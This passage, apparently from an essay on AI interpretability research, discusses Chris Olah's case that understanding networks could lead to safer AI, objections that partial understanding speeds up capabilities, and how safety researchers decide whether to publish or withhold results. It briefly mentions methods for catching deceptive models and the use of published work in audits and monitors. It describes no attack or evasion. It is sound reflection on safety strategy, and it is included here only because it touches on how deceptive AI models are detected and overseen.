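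In this argument, if understanding turns out to be a better way to build AI than trial and error, progress speeds up, but developers also have a reason to adopt a safer method. If it doesn't, they carry on as before, and interpretability can still help with audits. Olah also hoped that some people might use AI as a microscope, a term he credits to Cammarata. They would train a network to predict things, look inside it to see what it had learned about the world, and make decisions themselves rather than let the network act. He thought such systems would probably lose out to ones that act on their own.

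Readers of the summary raised two objections. The first was that theorists, who explain existing models, would show experimenters, who build new ones, where to look. The experimenters would then quickly build stronger models that nobody understood yet, so the theorists would always be explaining the previous generation. The second was that partial understanding could be worse than none if it was enough to build a powerful system but not enough to make it safe. Another reader replied that in most of engineering, people who understand what they are building are more likely to get what they want, and that the objection needs several further assumptions to outweigh this. This reply is stronger if developers have time to learn from mistakes than if one mistake could be final.

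Olah's experience suggested that understanding neural networks was a long way from speeding up AI much. His group had found a cluster of neurons in an image network that dealt with curved surfaces, and wondered whether adding neurons there would help the network see in three dimensions. Other people added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. Olah's best example at the time of an improvement that came from understanding was a fix for checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, which mainly made the networks do what their designers intended.

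He had also asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all of them wanted it to help them improve their models. He concluded that the field would grow quickly once it could do that, but would also then start to increase capabilities. Potts recommends that the field achieve more "concrete wins" in improving models and diversify away from safety. Following Potts's advice would probably attract more talented people, and it would also lead the field to increase capabilities sooner.

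### What researchers keep to themselves

Someone who expects a result to be dangerous can decide not to publish it. Curiosity gives researchers little reason to withhold a result, since being interesting doesn't make it harmful to share, and scientists usually want others to see what they have found. Concern about risk can justify either publishing or withholding. A method for catching deceptive models helps more people if it is widely shared, while an insight into why some networks learn faster might be better left unpublished.

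Safety researchers have made different choices about publishing their work. In 2018, the year it published its series on embedded agency, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because they might help people build powerful AI sooner. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released the code for their natural language autoencoders, along with trained versions for popular open models. Olah published openly and helped found the journal Distill so that researchers could get credit for explaining networks. But he said in 2019 that he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities, a condition that a researcher motivated only by curiosity would not need.

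These examples suggest that motive affects what researchers withhold, but they don't separate motive from other influences. Academics need publications to get jobs, companies keep secrets for commercial reasons, and a researcher at a company may not have the final say over what is published. Nobody has compared how often curious and worried researchers with similar jobs hold back similar results, and any such count would miss results that were kept completely secret.

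Secrecy also hinders safety work. In the NIH data, companies' patents that drew on scientists' published articles were far more common than the scientists' own patents. If safety research works similarly, most of the people who could turn a result into a better audit or monitor don't know whoever discovered it, and can use the result only if it is published.
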